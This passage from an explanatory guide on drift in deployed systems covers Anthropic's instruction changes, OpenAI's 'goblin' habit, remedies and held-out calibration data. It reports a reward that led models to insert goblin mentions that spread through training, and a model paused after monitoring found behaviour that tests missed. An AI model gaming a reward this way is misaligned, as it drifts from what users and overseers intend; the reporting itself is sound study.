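- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short.

Neither staff use nor the evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Unrelated experiments hid the bug in most staff sessions, so staff were not testing quite the same product that customers used. Staff had also tested the shorter answers for several weeks without finding a decline. They later removed lines from the instructions to measure each line's effect on a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April. It said that more staff would use the public version and that it would run a broad set of tests for each model on every change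 to the instructions.

Of these cases, the one closest to slow drift began harmlessly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how successive models mentioned goblins and similar creatures more and more often. Evaluations did not reveal the problem, but users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a researcher noticed the creatures. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

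OpenAI found the cause by looking at subgroups. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The rate of mentions per response was about 78 times as high with that personality as without it. A reward intended to encourage the personality had favoured answers that mentioned goblins. The mentions then spread to answers without the personality, probably partly because later training used model-generated answers.

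Withdrawing the personality in March 2026 reduced the mentions but did not remove the habit. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy option. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data for later models. GPT-5.5 had already learned the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction in its programming tool to suppress the mentions, which did not address their cause.

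### Choose a response

The right response depends on the cause, the possible harm and how far the operator trusts the reference.

| Response | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the output by the measured gap | A small, steady error | The correction hides a growing fault |
| Recalibrate | A change in offset or scale | The new calibration fails in conditions it did not cover |
| Retrain | A lasting change in the relation between inputs and truth | Training uses up reference data and can introduce new errors |
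| Roll back | A fault that began with an update | The old version may no longer suit current conditions |
| Stop | Serious harm with an unknown cause or no quick repair | Users lose the system, and the fallback may be worse |

Correction, recalibration and retraining all copy errors from the reference into the system, so operators should first rule out a change in the reference. Rolling back and stopping do not carry this risk, so they are good temporary responses during the diagnosis if a sound earlier version or a safe fallback exists.

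Subtracting a constant works only if the error is about the same in every case. Suppose the air sensors read 11 when the true concentration is 10, and 33 when it is 30. Subtracting the average gap of 2 leaves them 1 unit too low in clean air and 1 unit too high in dirty air. Recalibrating them by dividing every reading by 1.1 removes both errors. If the relation between the signal and the concentration has changed in a more complicated way, the owner may have to retrain the calibration on new measurements.

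An automatic correction can also keep the alarm from going off. If software keeps subtracting the average gap of the previous four weeks, the remaining gap stays small, as it does with a moving baseline, while the sensors deteriorate further. Eventually they may fail in a way that subtraction cannot fix. The owner should keep charting the uncorrected gap and limit the total correction. If the drift is 0.05 unit a week and the limit is 1 unit, the correction would reach the limit after about 23 weeks, and someone would then have to inspect the sensors. Quet and Prandi's correction is similarly transparent, because the sea-level data include a field that lets users remove it.

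Rolling back to an earlier version of the model is fast, but it only fixes problems caused by the update. It can't fix an ageing sensor, and a flu model built before people's searches changed might be worse than the current one. Rerunning recent reference cases through the old version shows whether it would do better.

Stopping can be temporary. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, July 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused internal use of a model after monitoring revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access after adding new tests.

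### Hold back part of the reference

Once reference measurements have trained the system, they can no longer test it fairly. When an ordinary least-squares calibration includes an adjustable offset, the average gap on the data used to fit it is exactly zero, even if the calibration is poor elsewhere. The spread of the gaps also looks too small. With *n* measurements, *p* fitted parameters and a noise variance of *σ²*, the average squared gap is about

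$$\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{p}{n}\right) \text{ on the fitted data and } \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n}\right) \text{ on similar new data}.$$

With 40 measurements, 5 parameters and noise of 1 unit, these values are 0.875 and 1.125.

The owner of the air sensors might therefore collect 60 filter measurements, use 40 to recalibrate and hold back 20. The average gap on those 20 would have a standard error of about 0.22 unit, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a remaining offset of 0.63 unit. The owner should choose the 20 at random before recalibrating, and keep all measurements from one day in the same set so that the two sets don't share the same weather.

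An error in the filter sampler, such as a wrong flow reading, affects both the training measurements and those held back for testing, so a calibration that has learned the error will still pass the test. A second kind of reference solves this problem if it is never used in training. Quet and Prandi, for example, kept tide gauges out of training when they used Poseidon to correct TOPEX.

Once the owner has used held-back data to choose between calibrations, those data can join the training set, but the next test needs new held-back data. Routine monitoring produces new measurements anyway, so this need not take much extra work.

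A new system should run alongside the old one before replacing it. The two sides of TOPEX never ran at the same time, so Watson and colleagues could estimate the step between them only as −2.9 ± 2.5 millimetres. Every millimetre of error in that step changed the estimated rise by 0.059 millimetres a year. Jason-1 and Jason-2 measured the same water at nearly the same time during their handover, which reduced the uncertainty in the step between them to 0.5 millimetres.
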